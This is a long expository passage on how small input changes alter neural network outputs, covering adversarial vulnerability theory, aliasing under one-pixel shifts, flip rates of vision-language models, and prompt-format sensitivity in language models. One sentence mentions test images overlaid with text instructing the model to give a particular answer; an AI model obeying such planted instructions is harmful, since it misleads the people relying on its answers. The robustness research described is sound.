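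Normalization doesn't always reduce sensitivity. Batch normalization rescales each neuron by its mean and spread over the current batch of examples. *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (Yang, Pennington and colleagues, 2019) proves that batch normalization makes gradients explode in random networks without residual connections, whatever the weight variance. For ReLU and large batches, the squared gradient grows by a factor of about 1.467 per layer, so the gradient grows about 14,000-fold over 50 layers. A single training step greatly reduced the imbalance between layers. After training, batch normalization is usually a fixed rescaling based on stored averages, so the theorem doesn't describe a finished network.

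Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, usually apply layer normalization before each block, which rescales the values at each input position separately. Alekseev (2026), in *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers*, analysed them before training. The signal's mean square grows in proportion to depth, and normalization divides by it, so later blocks add less and less to a perturbation. If, for illustration, block $b$ multiplies the perturbation's squared length by $1+1/b$, a hundred blocks multiply it by 101, whereas a constant factor of 2 per block would give about $10^{30}$. If a tanh-like function replaces the normalization, the extra term shrinks only like $1/\sqrt b$. With factors of $1+1/\sqrt b$, a hundred blocks multiply the squared length by about 15 million.

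In trained language models, the gain also varies with depth. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, measured it in the components of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small open model. The feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately, stretched random perturbations on average in all but the first few layers. The attention blocks, which mix information between positions, had a largest gain above 1 in every layer. Normalization counteracted this by removing the part of a perturbation that points along the signal and dividing the rest by the signal's size. When the researchers slightly perturbed one position, the difference grew rapidly in the first few layers, stayed level through the middle layers and shrank in the last ones. A second model, Phi-4-mini, behaved the same way. Multiplying a constant gain by itself 50 times would therefore describe these models badly.

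The architecture of convolutional networks adds another source of sensitivity, aliasing. When a layer skips pixels, its output depends on how the image lines up with the pixel grid.

### What training adds

Training can greatly increase a network's gain, which is the output change divided by the input change. Kent searched for perturbations that changed the output as much as possible in convolutional networks with the same architecture before and after training. In networks with 32 channels per layer, the gain was 0.75 before training and 579 after with two layers, and 109 before and 3,163 after with 32 layers. However, the untrained networks received random noise as input and the trained ones received photographs of food, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

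Part of the increase may come from larger scores (logits). With two classes and a score difference $\ell$ in favour of the correct one, the cross-entropy loss is $\ln(1+e^{-\ell})$. This falls from 0.127 at $\ell=2$ to 0.00005 at $\ell=10$ but never reaches zero. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, multiplying all its scores by a constant larger than 1 lowers the loss, so training tends to keep enlarging the scores unless something limits them.

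Multiplying every score by 10 makes the Jacobian and every margin ten times larger, so the same perturbations flip the answer. It does change the confidence near a boundary. For example, a perturbation that moves $\ell$ from 0.1 to $-0.1$ lowers the probability of the first class from 0.52 to 0.48 before the multiplication, and from 0.73 to 0.27 after it. Larger logits therefore explain why probabilities swing more under both ordinary and worst-case changes, but not why answers flip.

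Reliance on many weakly predictive features explains flips. Suppose an input has 10,000 features, each equal to 0.05 for one class and $-0.05$ for the other, plus independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The sign of one feature matches the class 52% of the time. The sum of the features has a mean of 500 or $-500$ and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is wrong about three times in ten million, and no other rule is more accurate on this data.

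Shifting every feature by 0.1 against the true class moves the mean of the sum from 500 to $-500$ and flips nearly every answer, although the shift is a tenth of the noise already present in each feature. Independent random noise of the same size moves the sum by only about 10 and flips almost no answers. This explanation predicts extreme sensitivity to worst-case changes and very little to random ones. An ordinary change could still cause errors if it pushed many features the same way, as JPEG compression might when it removes fine detail across a whole picture. The sensitivity in this example doesn't depend on overfitting or faulty training, but the example doesn't show how closely real image classifiers resemble it.

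Training also leaves some directions of input space alone. For one example $x$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the first layer's weights is $\delta x^\top$, where $\delta$ here stands for the error signals that reach that layer. Plain gradient descent therefore only adds multiples of training inputs to the rows of the weight matrix $W_1$. If a direction $v$ is perpendicular to every training input, $W_1v$ keeps its random initial value. In the MNIST digits, for instance, the corner pixels are always black. If black is stored as zero, the weights that a fully connected network attaches to those pixels never move, and painting a corner white produces whatever response the random weights happen to give. (Weight decay, which shrinks all weights during training, would reduce it.)

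Few directions are unconstrained in this strict sense when there are more training images than pixels per image, and convolutional networks share weights between positions. But many fine-grained patterns barely vary in photographs, so training presumably has little effect on how a network responds to them.

Sensor noise spreads over all directions, including these, so this explanation predicts some sensitivity to ordinary changes, but much more to deliberately chosen ones. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 10,000 unconstrained pixels, with random Gaussian weights. If an attacker shifts every pixel by the same amount, choosing each sign to do the most harm, the score moves about 80 times as far as it typically does under independent noise with a standard deviation equal to that amount.

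### Fitting noisy labels

Mislabelled training data can force a network to be sensitive. If two nearly identical images carry different labels because somebody made a mistake, a network that reproduces both labels has to change sharply between them. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove a general bound that doesn't need near-duplicates. Take $n$ training points in $d$ dimensions, with numerical labels that contain noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and a family of functions with $p$ parameters. If a function $f$ from the family has a mean squared error of at most $\sigma^2-\epsilon$ on the training data, so that it fits part of the noise, then with high probability

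$$L\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

where $L$ is its Lipschitz constant and the sign $\gtrsim$ hides constants and logarithms. With $p=n$ parameters, about enough to fit $n$ labels at all, the bound is of order $\sqrt d$. Bringing it down to a constant takes about $nd$ parameters, which for ImageNet would be 180 billion.

The proof requires the input distribution to satisfy isoperimetry, which means that a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ stays within roughly $L/\sqrt d$ of its average on nearly all inputs. Points spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 have this property. As *The Price of Robustness* (2026) explains, such a function hardly varies, so it is unlikely to match random noise in the labels. Very roughly, one fixed function matches the noise at $n$ points with probability $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A family with $p$ parameters contains about $e^{p}$ meaningfully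 different functions, again ignoring logarithms. For one of them to match the noise, $p$ must be at least about $nd/L^2$, which rearranges to the law.

The bound also requires that $f$ depend smoothly on its parameters and that the parameters not be extremely large. The isoperimetry assumption matters more. Without it, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves a bound of only $\sqrt{n/p}$, which does not depend on dimension and which two-layer networks achieve for some data sets. Photographs fill a small part of pixel space, so the dimension that applies to them may be far below the number of pixels.

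Even where the law holds, it implies only that the function is steep somewhere, perhaps just around a few mislabelled examples. It concerns squared error, not changed labels, and because it is a lower bound, it does not guarantee that a large network will be smooth after ordinary training. The law is therefore evidence about worst-case sensitivity and does not predict sensitivity to noise or compression.

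### Networks that nobody has trained

The strongest argument against blaming training alone comes from networks that have never seen any data. Consider a random linear classifier whose answer is the sign of $w\cdot x$, where $w$ has $d$ independent Gaussian entries of variance 1. The score is typically about $\|x\|_2$ in size, and the length of $w$ is about $\sqrt d$. The nearest input with the opposite answer is therefore at a distance of

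$$\frac{|w\cdot x|}{\|w\|_2}\approx\frac{\|x\|_2}{\sqrt d}.$$

A perturbation of length $r$ in a random direction changes the score by only about $r$, so it must be roughly as long as $x$ to flip the answer. For an image with 150,528 values, $\sqrt d$ is 388, so the smallest perturbation that flips the answer is about 0.3% of the image's length, compared with about 100% for random noise. This classifier has a single layer and doesn't amplify noise relative to the signal.

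Deep random networks behave similarly under certain conditions. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) recounts earlier proofs for fully connected ReLU networks, first for a fixed number of layers of decreasing width and later without restrictions on width. A 2025 proof extended the result to convolutional networks but needed larger perturbations. Daniely and Mehalel reduce the perturbation size to order $\|x\|_2/\sqrt d$, provided that most input values are not close to zero.

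The proof uses three bounds that hold together with high probability: the output at $x$ is at most a constant $a$ in size, its gradient has a length of at least $C$, and the gradient changes by at most $C/3$ within a distance of $2a/C$. Following the gradient over that distance therefore changes the output by at least $\tfrac{2a}{C}\cdot\tfrac{2C}{3}=\tfrac43a$, which is enough to reverse its sign. A slightly longer argument shows that a single gradient step suffices with probability at least 0.95. The theorem covers two-class classifiers with a fixed number of layers, widths that don't grow too fast, and a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU.

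So noisy labels, overfitting and weak features can't be necessary for adversarial vulnerability. But this doesn't rule out training as a cause. A random network's outputs are meaningless, and training could in principle increase the margins relative to the gradients. The theorems don't establish whether it does, and neither do Kent's measurements, which track how far the output moves without comparing that to the margin.

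The linear example also does not explain why ordinary changes flip answers, since it predicts that random noise will rarely do so unless the input starts close to a tie. Many of Cidon and colleagues' unstable photographs were low-confidence cases. Unlike random noise, small shifts and compression change many pixels in a coordinated way, and we cannot determine how often they flip an answer from the average gain or the worst-case distance.

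## How often do small ordinary changes to an image alter the answer?

Slightly brightening or darkening a picture still changes some answers from strong models released in 2026. Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, asked four vision-language models science questions about pictures and shifted the pictures' exposure by about half a camera stop in either direction. GPT-5.5 changed its answer on 9.6% of the images and Claude Opus 4.8 on 21.7%. Two smaller open models, Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B, changed theirs on 47.6% and 62.4%.

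These rates are high partly because each image got 15 random exposure shifts, and a single changed answer was enough to count the image as flipped. For GPT-5.5, the average flip rate per shift could be as low as 0.64%, if only one of the 15 shifts changes the answer on each affected image, or as high as 9.6%, if all 15 do. Some flips by the two closed models may also come from random word choice, because the researchers switched off sampling only where that option was available.

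Wani, Suglia and colleagues (*Same Answer, Different Representations*, 2026) and Rosenfeld and colleagues report both kinds of rate. They shifted pictures cyclically by up to 16 pixels, so columns that left one side reappeared on the other.

| Model | Changes per image | Flip rate per change | Images with at least one flip | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 exposure shifts | 0.6–9.6% | 9.6% | Jung and colleagues |
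| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 exposure shifts | 1.4–21.7% | 21.7% | Jung and colleagues |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 8 cyclic shifts | 6.2% | 16.8% | Wani and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 8 cyclic shifts | 8% | 19% | Rosenfeld and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8 cyclic shifts | 7% | 17% | Rosenfeld and colleagues |

Most of these flips don't show up in accuracy. In one set of 27,944 shifts, Wani and colleagues counted 694 that turned a right answer wrong and 618 that turned a wrong answer right, so accuracy fell by less than 0.3 percentage points. Jung and colleagues found that the two open models were right on only about 30% of the images whose answers flipped, and concluded that most flips are errors. But many of the original answers to those questions were presumably wrong too.

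Larger models do not reliably change their answers less often. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma-3 was more accurate than the 4-billion-parameter version on the same test (53% versus 47%), but at least one change flipped its answer on 67% of images, compared with 47% for the smaller model. The changes included text written across the picture, and some of that text was an instruction to give a particular answer, which is closer to an attack than to an ordinary change. In Jung and colleagues' comparison of four models from different developers, the more accurate models flipped less, but four models are too few to tell why.

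### Which answers flip

Some questions are much more sensitive than others. On a general test of image understanding, Rosenfeld and colleagues found that small shifts affected 31% of counting questions, but 14% of questions about the overall scene. Different models also tend to change their answers on the same images. Of the 41 images on which GPT-5.5's answer changed, Qwen3-VL-8B's answer also changed on 31.

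Stable answers are more often correct. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right on 79% of questions overall and on 88% of those where its answer stayed the same under every visual change. Rosenfeld and colleagues used the stability of small open models' answers to predict which of Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers were correct. At 92% precision, this method identified 40% of the correct answers, compared with 21% using Gemini's own confidence.

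Confidence predicts stability well when the answer is a single word or letter, with a correlation of 0.76 in the same study. It seems to be less useful when a model writes out its reasoning first. Jung and colleagues found that the chance of the answer changing stayed between 48% and 60% whatever the model's margin on the original image.

They also compared the original and perturbed runs word by word. When the two runs preferred different next words after the same text, the probabilities of the two most likely words were less than 0.3 apart in 93% of cases, compared with 12% at the other steps. A long answer probably contains several such near ties, and a different choice at any of them can change the reasoning that follows. In one example, the two texts were identical until one continued with "a new task" and the other with "another task", and they ended in different answers.

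Jung and colleagues tried to prevent this by weakening the part of the model's internal state that typically changes when an answer flips. They did so only when the model's top answers were nearly tied. For exposure shifts, the method restored 64.5% of Qwen3-VL-8B's flipped answers, but it also changed 12.6% of the model's answers on unaltered images.

### The standard benchmarks

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P, two benchmarks that made tests of ordinary changes routine for image classifiers. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, at five strengths, and measures how often the classifier is wrong. It doesn't measure how often the classifier's answer changes, and its stronger corruptions are not small changes.

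ImageNet-P comes closer to measuring input sensitivity. It turns each image into sequences of slightly different frames, using ten kinds of change such as brightness, tilt and scale. *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (2019) gives the formula for the flip probability under a change of kind $p$:

$$\mathrm{FP}_p=\Pr\big[f(x_t)\neq f(x_{t-1})\big],$$

where $x_t$ is frame number $t$. (Noise needs a slightly different calculation because its frames have no natural order.) The benchmark divides this by the flip probability of AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, and averages over the ten kinds. A "mean flip rate" of 50% therefore means half as many flips as AlexNet, which is different from flips on half of the frames.

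Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no improvement in relative corruption robustness from AlexNet to the much more accurate ResNet classifiers. *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019) later reported significant gains on both benchmarks, which may be partly because its training included random image changes.

### One-pixel shifts

An even smaller change had already caused trouble. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, moved or enlarged pictures by a single pixel. The revised version of 2019 covers six trained networks, three each from the software libraries Keras and PyTorch, and 1,000 random ImageNet images. It uses four protocols:

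- Crop: cut a random square out of the photograph, enlarge or shrink it to the network's input size, then move the square diagonally by one pixel.
- Black border: shrink the photograph to about 100 pixels, place it at random in a black frame, then move it by one pixel.
- Filled border: do the same, but fill the black area with averages of nearby colours.
- Resizing: keep the small photograph in place on black and enlarge it by one pixel, for example from 100 to 101.

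People can't see the difference between the images in any of these pairs. Yet the top answer changed in 6–7% of cases for the PyTorch networks under the crop protocol, and in 18–20% with a black border. For some combinations of network and protocol, the rate approached 30%. The rate depends on more than the network's design, since the Keras version of ResNet-50 changed its top answer on 14% of the crops and the PyTorch version on 6%.

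Azulay and Weiss fixed each protocol in advance and applied it to every image, whereas an attacker would try many changes on each image and keep one that works. So the 30% is the flip rate without any search, and an attacker free to choose the shift could flip at least that share of the images.

### Why one pixel matters

The result was surprising because these are convolutional networks. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position, so moving the image by one pixel should move the layer's output by one pixel. If the network then averages over all positions, the average should stay the same, apart from effects at the border.

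This reasoning fails because most such networks also subsample. To save computation, they keep only some of the outputs, such as every second one. Mouton, Myburgh and Davel (2021), in *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs*, give an example with a single row of numbers. The filter adds each value to the one two places further on:

| Input | All outputs | Every second output | Total of those kept |
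|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 0 1 2 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 2 1 2 0 0 | 0 1 1 0 | 2 |
| 0 0 0 0 0 1 2 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 1 2 1 2 0 | 0 0 2 2 | 4 |
| 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 2 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 1 2 1 2 | 0 0 1 1 | 2 |

The full set of outputs always adds up to 6. A shift of one step doubles the total of the subsampled outputs, because subsampling then keeps different outputs. A shift of two steps restores the original total.

The sampling theorem gives a condition under which subsampling is harmless. If the sampling rate is at least twice the highest frequency in the signal, the samples determine the whole signal. Each value $r(x)$ is then a weighted sum of the samples, $r(x)=\sum_i B(x-x_i)\,r(x_i)$, where $B$ is a fixed interpolation function. Azulay and Weiss add this up over all positions:

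$$\sum_x r(x)=\sum_i r(x_i)\sum_x B(x-x_i)=K\sum_i r(x_i),$$

where $K$ is the same for every sample. A shift doesn't change the left side, so it can't change the total of the samples either. When the signal contains finer detail than the samples can capture, the detail turns into a false coarse pattern that depends on where the sampling grid falls. This is aliasing, and most convolutional networks do nothing to prevent it.

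Each round of subsampling makes the grid coarser. In InceptionResNetV2, one of the six networks, the final grid points are 60 pixels apart, so Azulay and Weiss expect exact invariance for only one shift in 3,600. They also trained classifiers on the intermediate layers of three networks. A one-pixel shift changed the answers of classifiers on early layers less than 5% of the time, and this rate rose with depth.

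Subsampling can also help, since it makes the shift smaller. In the row 2 2 3 3 1 1 2 2, each number appears twice, so taking every second number gives 2 3 1 2 both before and after the row shifts one step to the left. Mouton and colleagues found that subsampling made networks more stable on handwritten digits, where neighbouring pixels are usually alike. On small colour photographs, it helped clearly only when the network first pooled over areas of at least 3 by 3 values, which makes neighbouring outputs more alike.

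### Why training does not remove the problem

These networks were trained on random crops, so an image and the same image shifted by one pixel were equally likely to appear in training. Azulay and Weiss argue that this teaches invariance only for images similar to the training images. Photographers tend to frame things in the same way, and nearly every ImageNet photo of a Tibetan terrier is a centred close-up of the dog's face. A network can fit all those photos without learning to recognise a small terrier in a corner.

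To test this, they compared the internal features of each test image with those of its ten most similar training images. Under the crop protocol, which matches the training procedure, one-pixel shifts almost never changed the answer on the most typical images but changed it nearly 30% of the time on the least typical ones. Networks also tend to be less confident about unusual images, so near ties between answers may explain part of the difference. Confidence also predicted which answers would change, though apparently less well than similarity did.

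One objection is that a small photograph on a black background looks nothing like the training data. Azulay and Weiss reply by distinguishing full invariance, which holds for any pattern, from partial invariance, which holds only for patterns like those in training. Their results show that the networks lack full invariance. This is a fair answer to people who believed the convolutional design guaranteed it, but it also means the 6% under the crop protocol is a better estimate for ordinary photographs than the 30%.

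Adding shrunken and shifted images to the training set helped mainly with test images made the same way. Removing all subsampling worked perfectly on small images and left accuracy about the same, but it takes too much computation for large images.

### Blurring before subsampling

The textbook remedy for aliasing is to blur a signal before subsampling it, which removes detail that the samples can't capture. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) added this step to standard networks. Max-pooling, for example, normally takes the largest value in each small area and subsamples in the same step. Zhang's version computes this maximum at every position, blurs the result and then subsamples. Adding the blur improved both accuracy and consistency under shifts on ImageNet.

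The improvement was partial. Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's networks and found that a one-pixel shift still changed about 15% of answers when a small picture sat inside a larger frame. On the least typical crops, the rate was up to 20%.

The remaining problem is that nonlinear functions create new fine detail after the blur. Azulay and Weiss take a row with a single 1, blur it and keep every second value. This gives 0 4 4 0, or 1 6 1 0 if the 1 starts one place further left. Both add up to 8, but if the next step keeps only values above 5, the totals become 0 and 6.

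*Alias-Free Convnets* (Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry, 2023) addresses aliasing from the nonlinear functions as well as from the subsampling. With polynomials as the nonlinear functions, its networks are invariant by construction to cyclic shifts, including shifts of a fraction of a pixel.

### Vision transformers

Newer image models often use transformers, which have a similar problem at the first step. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, so a one-pixel shift moves a column of pixels from every patch into the next one. Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, found that a random cyclic shift changed the answer of XCiT-Small, a transformer with some convolutional layers, on 8.6% of ImageNet test images.

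They then built a version with most of the aliasing removed. Its attention layers combine information from different positions only through sums such as $\sum_n k_n q_n^\top$, where $k_n$ and $q_n$ are vectors that the layer computes at position $n$. A cyclic shift by whole positions only reorders the terms, so the sum stays the same. If there is no aliasing, the sum also stays the same under fractional shifts. The flip rate fell to 0.5% for whole-pixel shifts and 0.6% for half-pixel shifts. Accuracy stayed almost the same, but training took 487 hours instead of 69.

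A less demanding option is to run an existing model several times with the patch grid in different places and average the results. *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (Ercan, 2026) tested this with DINOv3, a recent image model from Meta, on labelling every pixel in street scenes. Averaging over four grid positions raised the score from 52.9 to 53.5 out of 100 but took about four times as long. Averaging over ordinary shifts gave 53.2, so the position of the patch grid had only a modest effect on this task.

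### Realistic shifts and very large training sets

When a camera turns slightly, part of the scene leaves the picture on one side and new content enters on the other, unlike in a cyclic shift. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, imitated this by moving the frame within a larger photograph. They used 1,000 ImageNet images in which the object stayed visible throughout, and included models trained on far more data than earlier networks.

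A random one-pixel shift changed the label in 2.4% of cases for DINOv2, a predecessor of DINOv3, and in 5.6% for OpenCLIP, which was trained on two billion captioned images. The rate for a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet was 5.5%, so a huge training set doesn't guarantee stability. The alias-free convolutional network was no longer perfectly stable, but its rate was lower, at about 1%.

The paper is better known for a figure of about 40%, which comes from a test of image similarity rather than labeling. For each image, Shifman and Weiss used the model's internal representation to find the most similar of 1,300 other pictures from the same class. For about 40% of the images, at least one shift of a single pixel changed which picture was most similar. This test is much finer than recognizing the class, and it counts an image if any shift changes the result, even if a typical shift does not.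 Counted the same way, the label changed on 6.6% of images for DINOv2 and 14.6% for OpenCLIP.

No useful classifier can be invariant to every realistic shift. If two pictures are placed side by side, the frame can slide from one to the other, one column at a time. If no step changed the answer, both pictures would get the same answer. Since this applies to any two pictures, the classifier would give every picture the same answer. Cyclic shifts only rearrange a single picture, so this argument doesn't rule out invariance to them. Worst-case certificates rarely cover either kind of shift, since even a one-pixel shift can have a larger norm than they allow.

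What can be limited is how often a flip happens. Shifman and Weiss score every possible smaller crop of the image with a fixed function and give the network only the crop with the highest score. After a small shift the same crop usually still wins, so the network receives exactly the same pixels. In an image $n$ pixels wide, a crop $k$ pixels wide can sit at $s=n-k+1$ positions in each direction. For shifts of up to $\Delta$ whole pixels, the probability that any shift changes the answer is at most

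$$1-\frac{(s-2\Delta)^2}{(s+2\Delta)^2},$$

provided that the winning crop is equally likely to be anywhere in the image. With $n=256$, $k=150$ and $\Delta=1$, this is about 7%. In their tests with DINOv2, the share of images whose label some one-pixel shift could change fell from 6.6% to 1.3%. Accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.7%, because a smaller crop contains less of the picture.

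## How much do small changes in a prompt, or in the arithmetic, alter what a language model says?

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) moved GPT-4o's score on a standard multiple-choice test from 79% to 33% by changing only the punctuation between the examples in the prompt (*A single character can make or break your LLM evals*). Other studies find much smaller effects, partly because they score the answers differently. A language model can also give different answers to the same prompt, because computers round numbers and the rounding depends on what else the machine is doing.

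### What counts as a small change to a prompt

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. No token lies halfway between "fever" and "pyrexia", so text can't be changed gradually the way a pixel can be made slightly brighter. Researchers therefore measure the size of a change in several ways, which often give different results.

Edit distance counts the characters inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into another. Misspelling "diabetes" as "diabetees" takes one edit, and writing "five mg" instead of "5 mg" takes four. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) lists both as harmless changes to a medical prompt. But changing "5 mg" to "50 mg" also takes one edit and multiplies the dose by ten.

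Embedding distance compares the lists of numbers that represent two texts inside a model. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, found that typos moved the internal state of Qwen1.5-4B further than paraphrases did, although a paraphrase replaces whole words. Their explanation is that a misspelt word breaks up into different tokens, while a paraphrase keeps most of the prompt's tokens. Embedding distance can also understate a change in meaning. Alkaeed used similarity scores to select rewordings but concedes that such scores can miss a negation or the stage of a disease. One of the paper's rewordings replaces "auscultation" (listening to the body) with "stethoscope".

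Measuring prompt sensitivity requires rewordings that keep the meaning the same, and only a person or another model can judge whether they do. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, started from a public collection of human-written templates, the fixed wording around each question, and still had to remove some. One template turned a sentence-completion task into topic classification. Another asked what kind of answer the question "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" calls for. The correct response was "other location", which nobody could guess without a list of categories. Templates like these make every model look more sensitive than it is.

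### Total scores and single answers

A common measure of prompt sensitivity is the spread, which is the accuracy under the best wording minus the accuracy under the worst. Sadrieh recounts that in 2023, Sclar, Choi and colleagues found spreads of up to 76 percentage points between prompts that differed only in details such as separators, capital letters and spacing. Trying more wordings can widen the spread but never narrow it, so spreads from different studies are hard to compare.

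Like any comparison of accuracies, the spread misses changes that cancel. If one wording gets question 1 right and question 2 wrong, and another wording does the opposite, the spread is zero even though the result changed on every question. Sadrieh measures how much the spread misses with

$$\rho=1-\frac{\max_l \bar s_l-\min_l \bar s_l}{\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(\max_l s_{jl}-\min_l s_{jl}\big)},$$

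where $s_{jl}$ is the score on question $j$ under wording $l$, and $\bar s_l$ is the average score of wording $l$ over all $m$ questions. In the two-question example $\rho=1$. If the same wording is best for every question and the same other wording is worst, $\rho=0$.

Across four models and 11 test sets, $\rho$ averaged 54%, so the spread left out more than half of the variation on individual questions. On HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, $\rho$ was as low as 7%, because a few templates did badly on almost every question. It reached 93% on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

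Developers could report measures of prompt sensitivity when they release a model, but *POSIX* (2024), which proposes an index for it, notes that model announcements often don't mention the subject.

### A single separator

Prompts often include a few solved examples before the real question, to show the model what form its answer should take. Su and colleagues kept the examples and the question fixed and changed only the character between the examples, trying 30 in all. These are the results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers subjects from history to mathematics:

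| Model | Best separator | Worst separator | Spread (points) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.0% (newline) | 33.7% (ampersand) | 18.3 | 3.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.2% (exclamation mark) | 64.2% (closing bracket) | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.0% (exclamation mark) | 41.5% (hash) | 23.5 | 5.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.2% (exclamation mark) | 30.8% (question mark) | 29.4 | 6.0 |
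| GPT-4o | 78.6% (at sign) | 33.0% (question mark) | 45.6 | 8.8 |

By choosing the separator, the researchers could put any of the models they ranked in first place.

The spread overstates the typical effect. GPT-4o averaged 69.3% over all the separators, and the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance. A question mark after an answer may also seem to cast doubt on it, so this change isn't clearly neutral in meaning. The spread also depends on the test. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, it was 10.5 points for Gemma-2-9B and only 1.8 for Qwen2.5-7B.

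Using a larger model did not reliably reduce the spread. From the 8-billion-parameter Llama to the 70-billion-parameter one, it fell slightly on MMLU but rose from 29 to 40 points on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge.

Su and colleagues traced part of the effect to attention. In a task where the model has to look up a key among the examples, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. Using a newline instead of a space raised the attention score of the correct key by 25%. Stating in the prompt which character separates the examples raised Llama-3.1-8B's average on CommonsenseQA from 29.9% to 57.8%, which suggests that the model otherwise has trouble telling where one example ends and the next begins. Fine-tuning a smaller Llama on data with random separators did not help, perhaps because that data contained no solved examples.

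### Rewording medical questions

Alkaeed tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three medical models on 100 medical exam questions from MedMCQA, then replaced medical terms with synonyms in one set of changes and rearranged the sentences in another. The share of valid responses fell from 98–99% for the original questions to about 96% with synonyms and 93–95% with rearranged sentences. Rearranging the sentences also reduced the share of valid responses that followed the formatting instructions from 97–99% to 90–95%.

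In one example, a 72-year-old smoker has a productive cough, wheezing and a barrel chest. When words in the prompt were replaced with synonyms, the model still gave the correct diagnosis, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, but did not follow the required format. Rearranging a sentence changed its diagnosis to pulmonary oedema.

The numbers are weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that such models are unsafe. A fall from 99% to 94% is five questions in 100, and the share of valid responses isn't a flip rate. The method for choosing synonyms may also have changed the meaning of some questions, as the stethoscope example suggests. But a wrong diagnosis after a harmless rewording is serious even if rare, and the study is too small to estimate how often this happens.

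### What the derivatives explain

Liu and Chu treat two wordings of a question as two nearby points inside the model. Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the internal states for the two wordings at some layer, and let $g$ be the gradient at $h_0$ of the log probability of the correct answer $y$. To first order,

$$\big|\log p(y\mid h_1)-\log p(y\mid h_0)\big|\approx\big|g\cdot(h_1-h_0)\big|\le\|g\|_2\,\|h_1-h_0\|_2 .$$

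The right-hand side is an upper limit on how much the rewording can change the log probability, as long as the first-order approximation holds.

Liu and Chu measured both factors, the gradient and the distance between the two states, in 11 models with at most 4 billion parameters, using 12 templates and 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice tests. In Llama-3.2-3B, the gradient shrank from layer to layer, but the distance grew from almost zero to about 70, and their product tended to increase. Image classifiers tend to cluster images of the same class more tightly from layer to layer. They conclude that language models lack this clustering, so prompts with the same meaning move apart.

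This is only a partial explanation. For a given pair of prompts, the difference in log probability is the same whichever layer supplies $h_0$ and $h_1$, so if the limit rises from one layer to the next, it has become looser and the model hasn't become more sensitive. With a gradient of length 0.1 and a distance of 70, for instance, the limit would allow the probability to change by a factor of about 1,100, but the true change could be zero if the difference between the states is at right angles to the gradient. A distance of 70 may also be too large for a first-order approximation, which Liu and Chu acknowledge introduces some error.

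Other results in the paper support the account better. Within each family of models, those with a higher limit also had a higher PromptSensiScore, an existing measure of prompt sensitivity. Forcing the two states to be equal at a chosen layer reduced prompt sensitivity, though some reduction was to be expected because later layers then receive more similar inputs. In nine of the 11 models, the template explained more of the variation in the next token's score than the question did. This is not very surprising, since a template can determine whether an answer starts with a letter, a number or a word.

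### Training on many wordings

An obvious remedy is to train a model on several wordings of each question. Sadrieh did this with four Llama and Qwen models, two with about 1 billion parameters or fewer and two with 8 billion. The training data had more than 400,000 examples from 48 datasets, and the 11 test sets contained only kinds of task that were absent from that data.

For 57% of the weights in Llama-3.2-1B, at least two wordings of the same question gave gradients with opposite signs, so one would raise the weight and the other would lower it. Averaging the wordings' gradients lost about a fifth of their length. Sadrieh's method therefore finds the direction with the larger total gradient for each weight and averages only the gradients in that direction.

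This roughly halved the variance of individual answers across wordings in the two small models. The comparison leaves out questions that a model never got right, since consistent failure would otherwise count as stability. The method lost its advantage in the 8-billion-parameter models, which were already much more stable. Sadrieh trained these models with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights, and suspects that the gradients of those weights can't be combined one weight at a time.

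Consistency also didn't guarantee correctness. After this training, the small Llama answered four of six especially unstable questions the same way under every template, but one of those four answers was wrong. The gap in score between the best and worst templates also remained large, averaging between 34% and 57% of a model's mean score across all the training methods, depending on the model.

### How much of it is the scoring?

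Some measured prompt sensitivity comes from the scoring rather than the model. A scoring program that accepts only "B" will mark a correct answer wrong if the model writes "(2)". Other programs compare the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options instead of checking its written answer. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that such methods create much of the sensitivity that earlier studies reported.

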